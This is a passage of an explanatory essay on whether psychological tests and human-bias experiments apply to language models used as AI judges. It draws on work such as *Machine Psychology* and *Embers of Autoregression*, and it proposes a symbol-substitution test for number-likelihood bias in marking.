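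Critics of using human tests on models make a similar demand of the tests. Psychologists validate a test by showing that it measures what it claims to measure, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that they should use a sample that represents the people the test is for. Those samples did not include language models. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), citing Löhn and colleagues among others, notes that many psychological tasks rely on assumptions that don't transfer cleanly to machines. In anchoring experiments, for example, researchers usually assume that participants have to remember the anchor, but a model still has it in the prompt.

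Even if every use needs new human data, a model that stands in for human participants can reduce the amount researchers have to collect. They could use the model to find the most promising versions of a questionnaire, then give only those to people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) supports this kind of limited use. It found that models could help psychologists draft questions early in the development of a test, although experts and human participants would still have to check them.

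The same paper also tested the models' decisions and found that the models behaved less like people than like *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory. This makes them poor substitutes for people in a study of human bias, but a company would welcome the same tendency in a judge, unless it wants to predict which answer its customers will like. A judge without the customers' biases may predict their choices badly.

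### What human terms help researchers find, and what they hide

*Machine Psychology* (2023) proposes studying language models with methods from psychology because the models' behaviour is becoming more complex and taking new forms. For research on AI judges, these methods provide hypotheses to test and ready-made controls, such as the four combinations of validity and believability.

Such experiments can also uncover errors that people don't make, especially when researchers change the original task. One classic problem describes a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, and asks about the color of a cab in an accident. GPT-3 got the usual version approximately right. But when Binz and Schulz asked how likely it was that the cab was black, GPT-3 answered 20%, even though the green and blue cabs already made up 100% of the city's cabs.

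A researcher who starts from a list of human biases may never look for an error that isn't on it. For example, the GPT-3 base model almost always chose the last option in the decoy tests, which made its scores look like a slight reversal of the human bias. Nothing in the research on how decoys affect people would lead someone to suspect that the model was doing this.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, suggest that to understand a language model, we start from what developers trained it to do. They take this approach from cognitive science, which explains an animal's abilities by the problems it has to solve. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds a year, have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. A language model's main problem in training is to predict the next word, so McCoy and colleagues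 expected it to do better when the right answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. In another test, it counted 30 letters correctly but also answered "30" when there were 29, a number that appears much less often in text. Adding a sentence that gave the model no new information significantly improved its arithmetic, which is another reason for bias experiments to include a neutral sentence in the control prompt.

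These experiments considered only next-word training, which is a serious gap because developers also tune models to follow instructions and sometimes to reason. The same researchers later tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% on the least likely messages to 92% on the most likely. It was almost as accurate at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word as from the first, but used far more hidden reasoning to do so. The researchers conclude that an explanation has to cover every kind of training a model has received. Both models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current judges.

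Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking but shouldn't be a requirement. This is their reply to the argument that people are the right yardstick because they are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from what they write. They call it *mechanistic chauvinism* to assume that a model lacks an ability because it uses a different method from people. An AI judge that marks essays soundly by an unfamiliar method is still a good judge if it keeps doing so on new kinds of essays.

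The training-task approach also suggests a test that a list of human biases would probably miss. If a judge favours likely text, it may choose a mark partly because that number often appears in reviews and ratings. Researchers could replace the marks from 0 to 5 with arbitrary symbols, define each one in the rubric, and have the judge mark the same essays again. They would need to try several sets of symbols, because one set might be harder to use. If the judge consistently gave the top mark less often with symbols than with numbers, it probably chose 5 for some essays because of the number itself.
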